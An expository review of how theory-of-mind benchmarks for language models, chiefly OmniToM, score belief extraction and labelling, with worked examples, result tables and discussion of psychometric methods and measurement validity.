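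Models do two separate tasks. In belief extraction, they read a story and list what each character believes. In belief labelling, they receive the benchmark's own list of beliefs and choose seven labels for each one.

The stories come from *ToMBench* (2024). In 97 of them, someone holds a false belief, typically because an object moved while they were away. The others involve hints, social blunders, persuasion, jokes, lies, ambiguous behaviour or vague quantities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference beliefs and labels, following a procedure that the researchers had checked against human annotations of 21 other stories.

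About a third of the "belief propositions" (7,276) are facts that the narrator reports, not beliefs, and the benchmark assigns them to a special holder called "world". Characters hold the other 15,067, of which 12,763 are first-order beliefs.

### From labels for tests to labels for beliefs

The seven labels come from a classification of tests for young children. Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, found 220 measures in 830 studies. They sorted them into seven categories (including emotions, knowledge and beliefs) and 39 narrower abilities, and called the classification ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space). Tests of belief were the most common, appearing in 75.5% of the studies, and 47.7% of the studies used a change that a character doesn't see, as in the Sally–Anne task.

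ATOMS describes what a test measures. Its entry for "location false beliefs" covers understanding the false belief of someone who "did not witness or was not informed of" a change. This entry combines three properties: the belief is false, it is out of date, and its holder lacks information. A separate entry, in the knowledge category, covers understanding that people may not know what they haven't perceived. The Sally–Anne task requires both abilities, but Beaudoin and colleagues filed each measure only under the ability they thought it reflected best.

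Bawatneh and colleagues used ATOMS as a checklist of what their labels had to cover. For each kind of test, they asked which properties of a story's individual beliefs it depends on. For false-belief tests, the properties were whether a belief is true, who shares it, whether the text states it, how the holder acquired it and whether it is outdated.

Other researchers had already labelled individual beliefs in conversations. *Finding Common Ground* (Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues, 2023) extracted propositions from spoken dialogue and tracked which of them both speakers took for granted. *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (2024) turned this material into a theory-of-mind benchmark. Its labels record whether each speaker is certain that a proposition is true, thinks it possible, is certain that it is false or expresses no belief about it. A conversation has no narrator to establish what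 is true, so these labels describe conviction and agreement instead of truth. The stories in *OmniToM* have a narrator, so a belief can be labelled false, but no label records how sure the holder is.

### The seven labels

Each proposition gets exactly one value for each label.

| Label | Values | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Depth of nesting, with 0 for narrated facts |
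| Truth Status | True, False, Unknown | Whether the story supports the proposition, contradicts it or leaves it open |
| Knowledge Access | Private, Shared, Public | Whether one character, some characters or all of them have the information |
| Representation | Explicit, Implicit | Whether the text states the belief or the reader must infer it |
| Content Type | Location, physical state, identity, knowledge or belief, desire, emotion, trait, event | What the belief is about |
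| Mental Source | Narration, Perception, Memory, Testimony, Inference, Imagination, Unknown | How the holder acquired the belief |
| Context | Temporal, Deceptive, Counterfactual, Neutral | Whether the belief concerns a past state, results from deception or belongs to an imagined situation |

One of the seven labels records a belief's truth status, and another records whether the belief is stated or inferred. The belief's holder is recorded in a separate field, called the actor. A model has to fill in this field during extraction but is given it during labelling.

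OmniToM has no label for whether a belief's holder had access to the relevant information. Knowledge Access records how knowledge is distributed, and it counts a character's unshared belief as Private even if everyone witnessed the event behind it. If Alice moves an object and Bob misses the move, her correct belief about the object's location and his mistaken one are both Private, although only she knows about the move. Mental Source comes closer, because it records whether a belief came from seeing, hearing or inferring something, but it can describe only information that the holder received. The only sign that Bob missed the move is that no proposition about it appears under his name.

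The Temporal label is also broader than the property of being outdated, because it covers both outdated beliefs and accurate memories of how things used to be. A proposition labelled both Temporal and False is an outdated false belief. One labelled Temporal and True could be Alice's memory of where the ball was, or a belief that is correct only because Bob put the ball back. Each proposition gets only one Context value, so the labels cannot record that a belief is both outdated and the result of a lie.

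Bawatneh and colleagues compare OmniToM with six earlier benchmarks and credit none of them with scoring Knowledge Access separately. This seems unfair to FANToM, whose questions about who knows a fact measure how knowledge is distributed. However, FANToM lacks OmniToM's other labels for the same belief.

### Alice and Bob, belief by belief

The worked example in *OmniToM* is a version of the classic story. Alice and Bob are in a room with an object in a box. After Bob leaves, Alice moves the object to a safe. The annotation contains 21 propositions: seven facts, eight beliefs held by Alice and six held by Bob. The table gives the most important ones but omits their Content Type, which is Location for propositions of order 0 and 1 and Epistemic (about knowledge or belief) for nested ones.

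| Holder | Proposition | Order | Truth | Access | Representation | Source | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | The object is in the safe | 0 | True | Private | Explicit | Narration | Neutral |
| Alice | The object is in the box | 1 | True | Public | Implicit | Perception | Temporal |
| Alice | The object is in the safe | 1 | True | Private | Implicit | Perception | Neutral |
| Alice | Bob thinks the object is in the box | 2 | True | Private | Implicit | Inference | Neutral |
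| Bob | The object is in the box | 1 | False | Private | Implicit | Perception | Temporal |
| Bob | Alice thinks the object is in the box | 2 | False | Private | Implicit | Inference | Temporal |
| Bob | Alice thinks Bob thinks the object is in the box | 3 | True | Private | Implicit | Inference | Neutral |

Only two of the 21 propositions are false, and both are Bob's. He is wrong about where the object is and about what Alice thinks. His third-order belief is correct, because Alice does think that he thinks the object is in the box.

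"The object is in the box" appears under both Alice and Bob, with opposite truth labels. Alice's row records what she believed before she moved the object, while Bob's records what he still believes after the move. The rows have no field for time, so a reader has to infer the timing from their order and the Temporal label.

Some labels are debatable. Under the benchmark's rules, a belief that depends on something the holder saw earlier should have Memory as its source, but the source of Bob's belief about the box is labelled Perception.

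### Extracting the beliefs

In the extraction task, the model is prompted to list, in order, the narrated facts, the characters, each character's beliefs about the world, and their beliefs about one another's beliefs. GPT-5 judges the output by comparing it with the reference list. Matching propositions can be worded differently but must belong to the same character. For example, if "The object is in the safe" is in the reference list only for Alice and the model lists it under Bob, the model's proposition matches nothing. If the model also leaves it out of Alice's list, the reference proposition goes unmatched too.

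Each story gets three scores:

*P* = matched propositions in the model's list / all propositions in the model's list

*R* = matched propositions in the reference list / all propositions in the reference list

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is precision, which falls when a model adds propositions that aren't in the reference. *R* is recall, which falls when the model leaves out reference propositions. *F*₁ combines them and is high only if both are high. The benchmark score is the average *F*₁ over all stories.

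In one example, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office, but her colleague Xiao Li occupies it. A model lists six propositions, and all six match something in the reference, so precision is 100%. The reference also has six propositions, but the model's list matches only five of them. Two of the model's propositions together match one reference proposition, that Xiao Hong needs the office Xiao Li occupies, and none matches the proposition that the two women are colleagues. Recall is therefore 5/6, or 83%, and *F*₁ is 91%.

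No model came near that level on the whole benchmark. The table gives average *F*₁ scores, in percent, for all propositions and for each order. It omits GPT-5, which was the judge.

| Model | All | Narrated facts | First-order beliefs | Higher-order beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 61.6 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 58.0 | 81.1 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 56.5 | 86.1 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
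| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 55.8 | 80.8 | 51.5 | 46.5 |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 53.5 | 78.8 | 42.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.6 | 78.9 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 47.1 | 57.4 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7 | 71.2 | 36.6 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 37.2 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 31.4 |

The best overall score is 61.63%. The *OmniToM* project page still lists 57.69%, the best score before the researchers added Gemini-2.5 Pro. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models.

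Every model did worse on first-order beliefs than on narrated facts, by between 9 and 44 points. Mistral-Small was the best at extracting facts but sixth of nine at first-order beliefs, where the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B did better. Six of the nine models did better on higher-order beliefs than on first-order ones.

Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that models can follow the events of a story but have trouble tracking which character knows what. That probably explains part of the drop, but another part may come from disagreement over which beliefs to list. The narrator's facts are in the text, while a character has countless beliefs that a list could include. For example, one of Bob's six reference beliefs is that there is a safe in the room, and a model that omits it loses recall without having misunderstood Bob.

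Models that make opposite kinds of errors can also get similar *F*₁ scores. The overall scores of Gemini-2.5 Flash and Mistral-Large differ by about two points. Gemini-2.5 Flash wrote 24,258 propositions, and 45% of them matched nothing in the reference. Mistral-Large wrote only 8,785, and 14% of them matched nothing, but a list that short must have missed most of the reference propositions. Precision and recall are therefore more useful separately than combined for locating errors.

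### Labelling the beliefs

In the labelling task, every model labels the same reference propositions, so a model that would have left out Bob's false belief still has to label it. The score for each label is the share of a story's propositions where the model's choice matches the reference label, averaged over stories. Overall accuracy is the mean of the seven label scores. Gemini-2.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy at 85.95%, followed by Gemini-2.5 Pro at 85.54%.

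The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the ten models for each label.

| Label | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 71.9 | 97.3 |
| Truth Status | 65.6 | 86.5 |
| Knowledge Access | 56.1 | 74.6 |
| Representation | 54.3 | 89.0 |
| Content Type | 48.6 | 86.4 |
| Mental Source | 55.2 | 86.7 |
| Context | 74.6 | 93.0 |

Knowledge Access is the only label on which no model reached 75%. Mistral-Small scored highest on it but came fifth in overall accuracy. Scores vary more on Representation, where Gemini-2.5 Pro scored 89.0% and Gemma 54.3%, although Gemma scored 96.6% on Order. Context looks easy largely because about 92% of its reference labels are Neutral.

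First-order beliefs were the hardest to extract and to label. The models labelled them with an average accuracy of 72.2%, compared with 75.3% for higher-order beliefs. On first-order beliefs, the models got about 59% of Knowledge Access labels and 60% of Representation labels right.

Breaking the scores down by reference label shows where many of the errors are. These are the percentages of correct answers for propositions whose reference label is False, Shared, Implicit or Temporal.

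| Model | False | Shared | Implicit | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 78.2 | 84.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 79.4 | 51.6 | 83.3 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 47.2 | 79.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 65.1 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 61.3 | 14.6 | 62.4 | 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 59.2 | 38.0 | 42.0 | 29.2 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 46.3 | 9.9 | 39.6 | 0.5 |

Mistral-Small labelled 97% of true propositions as true but fewer than half of the false ones as false. Its lead on Knowledge Access came from the two common values, Private and Public, where it got 91% and 72% of labels right. It got only 10% of Shared labels right. Llama-3.3 labelled none of the outdated or remembered beliefs as Temporal.

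Gemini-2.5 Pro is an exception. It did better on Shared than on Private or Public, and its scores on the other three values were also fairly high. Llama-3.1 8B, which is not in the table, did slightly better on Implicit beliefs than on Explicit ones.

A model can choose the wrong label even when it has interpreted the character correctly. The prompt defined Temporal to include outdated beliefs, but a model could identify Bob's belief as outdated and still choose Neutral because nothing else about the situation seems special. A model could also misread Truth Status. Asked about Bob's belief that the object is in the box, it might answer True because it is true that Bob believes this.

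### The false-belief stories alone

*ToMBench* has multiple-choice questions about the same stories, so the researchers could compare accuracy on those questions with performance on the two belief tasks. They asked each question five times, reshuffling the options each time, and took the most common answer. The table covers only the 97 false-belief stories. All figures are percentages, and the extraction column gives *F*₁.

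| Model | Questions | Extraction | Truth Status | Knowledge Access | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 91.75 | 56.48 | 91.73 | 63.09 | 96.34 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 91.41 | 71.55 | 93.50 | 71.60 | 95.55 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 89.69 | 54.58 | 91.09 | 55.76 | 85.76 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 88.66 | 64.07 | 88.91 | 54.10 | 58.94 |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 85.22 | 71.28 | 84.76 | 56.49 | 80.30 |
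| Qwen3 32B | 83.33 | 57.32 | 84.79 | 57.34 | 51.37 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 59.79 | 72.39 | 86.49 | 54.72 | 48.33 |

Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Small answer the questions almost equally well, and their scores on Truth Status and Knowledge Access are also close. But they differ in two ways that question accuracy doesn't show. Mistral-Small leads by almost 27 points on identifying whether a belief is stated or inferred, while Llama-3.3 leads by more than nine points on extraction.

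Llama-3.3's main error is labelling inferred beliefs as stated. Across the whole benchmark, it got 97% of Explicit labels right and 54% of Implicit ones. This confusion is understandable in a false-belief story, because the text states that the object is in a box and the reader has to infer only that Bob believes it. A model that labels Bob's belief Explicit may detect that the words are in the text but miss that the text never attributes them to him.

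Over all seven kinds of story together, however, Llama-3.3 is better than Mistral-Small at telling stated beliefs from inferred ones, with a Representation score of 72.4% to 62.8%. On persuasion stories, it scores 83.4% and Mistral-Small 56.8%. The two models do differ in how they label these beliefs in false-belief stories, but which model does better depends on the kind of story.

The Knowledge Access scores are low even for models that answer the questions well. Six of the ten models (counting GPT-5, which is not in the table) scored between 54% and 58%. Such similar scores may reflect a shared weakness, or the models may all interpret Private and Public differently from the reference. In the worked example, for instance, Bob's departure is Public as a fact about the story, but Alice's belief that he left is Private. A model that labelled both Public would lose a point, even though it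 would be right that both characters know he left.

The Truth Status scores are less impressive than they look. In the worked example, a model that labelled every proposition True would score 90%, because 19 of the 21 are true. It would miss only Bob's two false beliefs, which make the story a false-belief story.

Gemma shows the largest mismatch between the tasks. Over all the stories, it ranks second of nine on extraction (*F*₁ of 58.03%) and ninth on the questions (53.95%). On the false-belief stories alone, it ranks first on extraction and last on the questions, so choosing a model by question accuracy would rule out the one whose list of beliefs best matched the reference.

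The mismatch does not establish that Gemma understands the stories but fails to use that understanding. Its *F*₁ averages over many propositions, most of them easy, so it could be high even if Gemma often missed the crucial false belief. Its low question score might also reflect trouble with multiple-choice questions. The other models' results are less contradictory, and Gemini-2.5 Pro comes first on both tasks over the full set of stories.

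### A shirt and some corn

*OmniToM* includes examples in which a model's answers can be compared with its list of beliefs. In one, Xiao Gang and Zhang Wei are on a terrace and find a shirt in a box. Zhang Wei leaves, and Xiao Gang moves the shirt to a drawer. Llama-3.3 answered six questions about this story correctly.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where is the shirt now? | Drawer |
| Where was it before? | Box |
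| Where does Xiao Gang look for it? | Drawer |
| Where does Zhang Wei look for it? | Box |
| Where does Xiao Gang think Zhang Wei looks for it? | Box |
| Where does Zhang Wei think Xiao Gang looks for it? | Box |

In the extraction task, the same model wrote that Xiao Gang believes "Zhang Wei knows Xiao Gang moves the shirt to the drawer". Zhang Wei had already left, so he could not have known this. The error contradicts the model's fifth answer, which was that Xiao Gang expects Zhang Wei to look in the box.

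The list also omits the false belief that the story is about, which is Zhang Wei's belief that the shirt is still in the box. The only first-order beliefs the model gave him are that there is a box, that there is a drawer, and that the shirt is in the box "initially". The word "initially" makes the last of these a true statement about the past.

A model could get all six questions right by following a simple rule, without a coherent picture of who knows what. It could answer "box" whenever a question asks about the past or about what Zhang Wei does or thinks, and "drawer" otherwise. Nothing in the example shows that Llama-3.3 used this rule, but the rule explains how a model can answer all six questions correctly and still give a faulty account of the characters' beliefs.

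In the second example, the answers and the list are wrong in the same way. Xiao Bei and Xiao Ming find corn in a box in a parking lot. Xiao Ming leaves, and Xiao Bei moves the corn to a briefcase. Llama-3.1 8B correctly answered the questions about where the corn was now, where it was before and where Xiao Bei would look. It then answered "briefcase" to all three questions that involved Xiao Ming's point of view, although the right answer to each was "box".

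The answer "briefcase" alone doesn't show whether the model misjudged what Xiao Ming knew or just named the real location. The model's list of beliefs supports the first explanation, because it includes "Xiao Bei moves the corn to the briefcase" under Xiao Ming's name.

The agreement is only partial, however. The list also includes Xiao Bei's belief that Xiao Ming thinks the corn is in the box. If the model had used that belief, it would have correctly answered where Xiao Bei expects Xiao Ming to look. Bawatneh and colleagues obtained the answers and the lists with separate prompts, and they warn against treating a list as a record of how the model reached its answers.

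The paper's other examples involve different properties. In one, Bohan sees Xiuya's enormous dog and tells her that she has an elephant, not a dog. Gemini-2.5 Pro correctly answered that he was joking, but its list treats his words as his belief and has him believing that she owns an elephant. In another, Xiaohua wants to play basketball but tells his father that he doesn't want to take part in any activities. Mistral-Small wrongly answered that he was telling the truth. Its list also treats what Xiaohua says as what he believes, giving him the belief that he doesn't want to take part. It also has his father knowing that Xiaohua wants to play, although the father never received that information.

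The last example concerns a belief that should have changed. Linda expects the office printer to be easy to use after her supervisor praises it. After an hour of error messages, she gets it to print and remarks that it really is super easy. Mistral-Large correctly answered that what she said was untrue and that she was mocking the printer. But when it listed her beliefs, it said she thought the printer was easy to use, both before she tried it and after it printed her document.

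## What a pattern of errors can and cannot show

Suppose a model has to take three steps to answer a false-belief question: follow the events, work out which of them Alice knows about, and answer from her belief instead of from the facts. Two imaginary models succeed at these steps at different rates.

| | Following events | Working out access | Answering from the belief | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
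| Model A | 98% | 80% | 95% | 74.5% |
| Model B | 80% | 98% | 95% | 74.5% |

Each final score is the product of the three rates (0.98 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.745). A and B have the same score but need different improvements. If A worked out access correctly 98% of the time, its score would rise to 91%, whereas following events perfectly would raise it only to 76%. For B it is the other way round.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, the models never guess, and errors never cancel out. If all the failures occurred on the same hard stories, both models could score as high as 80%. If no two failures occurred on the same story, both would score 73%. If the models guessed between two options after every failed step, both scores would rise to 87%.

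Errors in following the story distort the scores more when they lead to the right answer. A model that overlooks Bob's move will usually still answer "box", which is correct. If every failure to follow the events is of this kind, A scores 76% and B scores 94%, so B seems far better at reasoning about false beliefs even though it loses track of the ball in a fifth of the stories. Reality questions would expose the problem, because B would get only 80% of them right.

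### Items that isolate a skill

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, met this problem in school tests. Their solution starts with a table, the Q-matrix, which records which skills each item needs. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, analyse a basic model that uses such a table, known as DINA ("deterministic input, noisy output 'and' gate"). In DINA a respondent either has a skill or lacks it, and the chance of a right answer to an item is

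1 − *s*, if the respondent has every skill the item needs

*g*, if the respondent lacks at least one of them

Here *s* is the item's slip rate and *g* is its guess rate. A researcher uses many respondents' answers to estimate these rates and how common each combination of skills is.

Gu and Xu prove that the answers determine these quantities only if the table meets three conditions. First, each skill must have an item that requires only that skill. Second, each skill must be required by at least three items. Third, after one single-skill item per skill is set aside, no two skills may be required by exactly the same remaining items. A table for false-belief questions that meets all three conditions could look like this.

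| Item | Follow events | Work out access | Set aside the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the ball now? | Yes | No | No |
| Here is a list of events and who was in the room. Which did Alice see? | No | Yes | No |
| The ball is in the basket, but Alice thinks it is in the box. Where will she look? | No | No | Yes |
| Alice watches the move. Where does she think the ball is? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice misses the move. Where does she think the ball is? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
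| As in the previous row, but the prompt lists where the ball was after each event | No | Yes | Yes |

A benchmark with the three single-skill questions and a thousand classic items would fail the last condition, because every classic item needs all three skills. Collecting more answers would not help. Gu and Xu simulated a ten-item test of two skills, with a true guess rate of 20% for every item. One item tested each skill alone, and the other eight needed both. With 100,000 simulated respondents, guess rates of 32% and 5% for the two single-skill items fitted the answers exactly as well as rates of about 20% for both.

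The table's entries are assumptions about which skills each item requires. A model could answer the third item by repeating the place where the text says Alice thinks the ball is, and, as B's errors showed, a respondent can get the classic item right without following the move. DINA also gives each item a single guess rate for everyone who lacks a required skill, so it cannot describe models that use different shortcuts. For example, a model that always names the ball's current place and one that always names its first place succeed on opposite items.

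It also needs a varied population of respondents. Three skills make eight possible combinations, but a typical benchmark paper tests only about ten models. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, used answers from 2,765 models to 903 difficult mathematics problems. They grouped the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their text and solutions, then revised the table using the models' answers.

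The average guess rate was 15%. But a model credited with every skill a problem needed still solved it only 53% of the time on average, so the 28 skills left out much of what made the problems hard. Average mastery also ranked the models almost exactly as plain accuracy did (a rank correlation of 0.96), so the extra information is in the skill profiles. DeepSeek models, for example, averaged 0.58 on common divisors and multiples and 0.20 on vector operations. Such a profile describes real skills only if the table does.

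### Scoring facts and beliefs separately

A simpler approach is to report each kind of question separately. *AnaToM* (Suzuki, Ishigaki and Maeda, 2025) uses stories generated by a program that controls the number of people, objects and containers and the order of events. Each story has four actions, and each action is moving an object, entering a room or leaving one. These are the percentages of correct answers.

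| Question | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 70.8 | 92.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Reality | 97.1 | 88.3 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| First-order true belief | 45.1 | 52.0 | 57.4 | 82.9 |
| First-order false belief | 40.4 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 74.1 |
| Second-order true belief | 27.2 | 35.6 | 42.6 | 69.4 |
| Second-order false belief | 35.9 | 55.4 | 3.7 | 54.6 |
| Overall | 52.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 80.1 |

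Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini have overall scores less than three points apart, but GPT-4o-mini answers almost every factual question correctly and almost every question about second-order false beliefs incorrectly. These errors therefore can't come from losing track of the objects. GPT-4o-mini also wasn't simply reporting where the object really was, because it would then have answered nearly every true-belief question correctly, and it did not.

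The table rules out these explanations but doesn't establish the right one. Llama-3 70B's result is especially puzzling because it did twice as well on second-order false beliefs as on first-order ones. This could not happen if a second-order answer required all the steps of a first-order answer and one more. Either the model reached many of its second-order answers in another way, or the two kinds of question differ in something besides order.

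Changing one feature of the stories at a time gives better evidence. When Suzuki and colleagues raised the number of people from three to five, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on first-order false beliefs fell from 77.0% to 63.8%. Adding two objects or two containers left it at 76.8%. Longer descriptions are therefore unlikely to explain the drop, and Suzuki and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty tracking several people's perspectives. More people also means more entrances and exits to follow, so part of the difficulty may still come from following events. All four models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

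The order of events also affected accuracy. GPT-4o-mini got less than 1% of second-order false-belief questions right in two of the five sequences, both of which had the object move twice with nobody entering or leaving in between. GPT-4.1-mini did well on those sequences and had most trouble with first-order false beliefs when moves and departures alternated. Averaging over the sequences would hide this difference.

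### Supplying one of the steps

If a model fails because it can't do one step, doing that step for it should remove the errors. Pi and colleagues used this logic when they added missing inferences to the story of the transparent container. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whole benchmarks. Its method, called PDDL-MIND, uses a language model to translate a story into a list of formal actions, such as opening a cabinet or telling someone something. A program carries out the actions, ignores any that are impossible, and records the state of the world after each one. The language model then answers the question from that record.

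GPT-4o correctly answered 61.4% of the questions in MMToM-QA, a benchmark about household activities, when it reasoned step by step from the text. Its score rose to 77.4% when it was given the list of actions, and to 88.3% when it was given the program's record of states. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on such benchmarks mainly because they read and track events unreliably, and much less because they reason poorly about beliefs.

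The breakdown by question type gives a different picture.

| Model and question | Step by step from the text | With the record of states |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, beliefs | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4o, goals | 43.5 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, beliefs | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, goals | 51.5 | 89.0 |

Nearly all the improvement came on questions about what a person wanted. On this benchmark, the method therefore provides good evidence about errors in inferring goals but little evidence about false beliefs.

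Besides the state of the world, the record lists which objects each person has seen and which remarks each person has heard, which the program determines using rules the researchers wrote. Working out who saw what is part of theory of mind as defined here, so an improvement could come from following events or from being told who had access to them. An experiment could separate these by supplying the locations alone in one condition and the list of who saw what in another.

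Yi and colleagues also read 40 of GPT-4o's remaining errors, 20 each from MMToM-QA and a second benchmark. In 13 the record was wrong or incomplete. In one of these, the model had classed a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of a container, so the program stopped recording when someone opened it. In the other 27 the record was right but the reasoning was wrong. In one, Karen opened a microwave, saw chips and left them there, but the model concluded that she was looking for chips. We can't infer from these proportions how common each kind of error was at the start, because the program had already removed most of the errors.

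### OmniToM's diagnosis

*OmniToM* concludes from its extraction and labelling scores that models have trouble tracking which information each character has. The errors form a pattern across many models and two tasks, which is stronger evidence than any single example. But the pattern could have other causes, some of which can be tested with the benchmark's own checks.

In the corn example, Llama-3.1 8B's wrong answers matched its faulty list of beliefs. But the answers and the list came from separate prompts, so the match doesn't show what caused the answers. The model may have made the same mistake twice, or a different one each time. One test would be to correct the list, give it back to the model and ask the questions again. Gu and colleagues did something similar when they reminded models of the answers the models had given about what Mary knew, and the predictions of her behaviour improved.

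#### Unfamiliar conventions

A model can also lose points because it doesn't know how the benchmark uses its labels. The main results come from prompts that give instructions but no examples. On the 21 human-annotated stories, Bawatneh and colleagues also tried a fuller prompt with criteria for a good answer and two worked examples. The figures are percentages, and those for extraction are *F*₁ scores.

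| Model | Labelling, instructions only | Labelling, fuller prompt | Extraction, instructions only | Extraction, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 81.60 | 93.08 | 45.47 | 67.50 |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 89.49 | 93.76 | 53.14 | 70.13 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.47 | 92.94 | 51.67 | 64.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.34 | 91.14 | 49.45 | 67.82 |

The fuller prompt removed about 62% of Llama-3.3's labelling errors. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from eight points to less than three. For extraction, the prompt specified the kind of story and what to look for. In false-belief stories, that included the outdated belief of the character who missed the change, which Llama-3.3 left out of its list for the story about the shirt.

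The prompt left out some of the labeling conventions. Under the written rules, an unshared belief is Private even if everyone witnessed the event behind it. The prompt only instructed models to judge who could realistically know the proposition, and to choose Public if everyone had witnessed it together. A model could therefore follow the prompt and still disagree with the reference. The labels in the worked example of Alice and Bob are hard to predict from either the rules or the prompt. Bob's belief that there is a box in the room is Public, but his belief that Alice is in the room is Private, although both of them could see both things.

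The prompt also listed Memory and Perception without defining them. A model might follow the written rule and choose Memory for outdated beliefs like Bob's. It would then lose the point wherever the reference answer is Perception, as it is in the example.

In the benchmark's defence, worked examples can teach a model how to reason about access as well as what the labels mean. Bawatneh and colleagues report only overall labelling accuracy for this comparison, so the access errors may have remained while others disappeared. The false-belief stories are also so similar that a model could copy most of the labels from one labelled example to the next story. Even so, if two examples and a clearer prompt can remove the errors, a fixed inability to track what characters know is a poor explanation for them.

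#### Errors in the reference

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference labels, and nobody audited the finished set. On the 21 validation stories, Claude's labels matched the ones the human annotators agreed on for 89.2% of propositions on Knowledge Access and 88.7% on Truth Status. Before the three annotators settled their disagreements, they all chose the same Knowledge Access label 85.9% of the time. They were checking labels that Mistral-Small had already filled in, which may have made them agree more than they would have on a blank table.

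The best model matched Claude's access labels, which serve as the reference, 74.6% of the time. If Claude's labels differ from human ones on about 11% of propositions throughout the benchmark, that model would match human labels between 64% and 85% of the time. Faulty labels could therefore explain a good part of the shortfall on access, but not all of it.

Extraction scores depend even more on how researchers measure them. When Llama-3.3 replaced GPT-5 as the judge of which propositions matched, the *F*₁ scores of five models rose by 14.3 to 18.8 points. Llama-3.3 is the worse judge, agreeing with people on 75.9% of decisions compared with 87.8% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 is lenient too, since its matching gave an average *F*₁ of 64.5% on the validation lists, compared with 58.2% when people did the matching. Using reference lists written by Mistral-Large instead of Claude raised the scores of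 seven models by 1.6 to 7.1 points and put Gemma ahead of Gemini-2.5 Pro.

The ranking stayed mostly the same under both changes, so comparisons between models with widely separated scores are fairly safe. The absolute scores are much less informative. Claude reached an *F*₁ of only 72.9% against the human lists, with the fuller prompt, so Gemini-2.5 Pro's best score of 61.6% against Claude's lists does not mean that it missed or invented two-fifths of what the characters believe.

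#### Rare labels

Only 788 of the 22,343 propositions are False, and most Context labels are Neutral. A program that always chose the most common value would do well on some labels without reading the stories. The last column of the table weights each value of a label equally, however rare. The best model can differ from column to column.

| Label | Always the commonest value | Best accuracy | Best accuracy, values weighted equally |
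|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Status | 78.7 | 86.5 | 75.8 |
| Knowledge Access | 50.0 | 74.6 | 70.3 |
| Representation | 55.7 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Context | 91.5 | 93.0 | 79.0 |

Knowledge Access is by far the hardest of the four by plain accuracy, and it is still the hardest under equal weighting, though by a smaller margin. But models improved on the simple program more on Knowledge Access than on Truth Status or Context. The best model closed about half of the gap between the program's score and a perfect score on Knowledge Access, compared with 37% on Truth Status and 17% on Context. These results support the claim that access is difficult reasonably well, but whether it is the main difficulty depends on the measure.

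Output format also causes errors unrelated to beliefs. Qwen3 8B produced unusable output in 14.4% of its labelling runs, compared with almost none for most other models. It also scored only 73.4% on Order, a label on which most models exceeded 92%. The table format probably contributed to its low scores across all seven labels.

#### Small slices

Error localisation divides a benchmark into ever smaller parts, and each part is a smaller sample. For a model that is right on 80% of 97 independent items, the usual 95% margin is

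1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 97) ≈ 0.08

or about eight points either way. OmniToM has 97 false-belief stories, so the difference of one point between Mistral-Small and Llama-3.3 on the questions about them is no reason to prefer either model. Gemma's score, almost 30 points lower, is well outside the margin. All the models read the same stories, so comparing them story by story would usually give a smaller margin for the differences.

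The margin of error has to be based on the 97 stories rather than their 2,168 propositions, because errors within a story are not independent. If a model wrongly treats Bob as having seen the move, it will mislabel several propositions in that story for that one reason. Treating the propositions as independent would make the margin misleadingly small, at less than two points. OmniToM calculates its intervals by resampling whole stories, but it reports them only for the full benchmark and not for each kind of story.

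Even the wider margin applies only to new stories of the same type. The stories about the shirt and the corn have the same plot, with different names, places and objects. Another hundred like them would make the score more precise but would not show how the model handles lies or objects that someone puts back.

### Does the score measure the ability?

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity. Of these, 61.2% aimed to measure an ability with several components, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

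Their advice supports OmniToM's aim. They recommend measuring the components of an ability separately, testing unrelated demands such as output format on their own, and analysing errors. They argue that most errors on a valid benchmark should be failures of the ability it is named after. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they suggest recording how much reading comprehension and how much reasoning each problem requires, which is in effect a graded Q-matrix.

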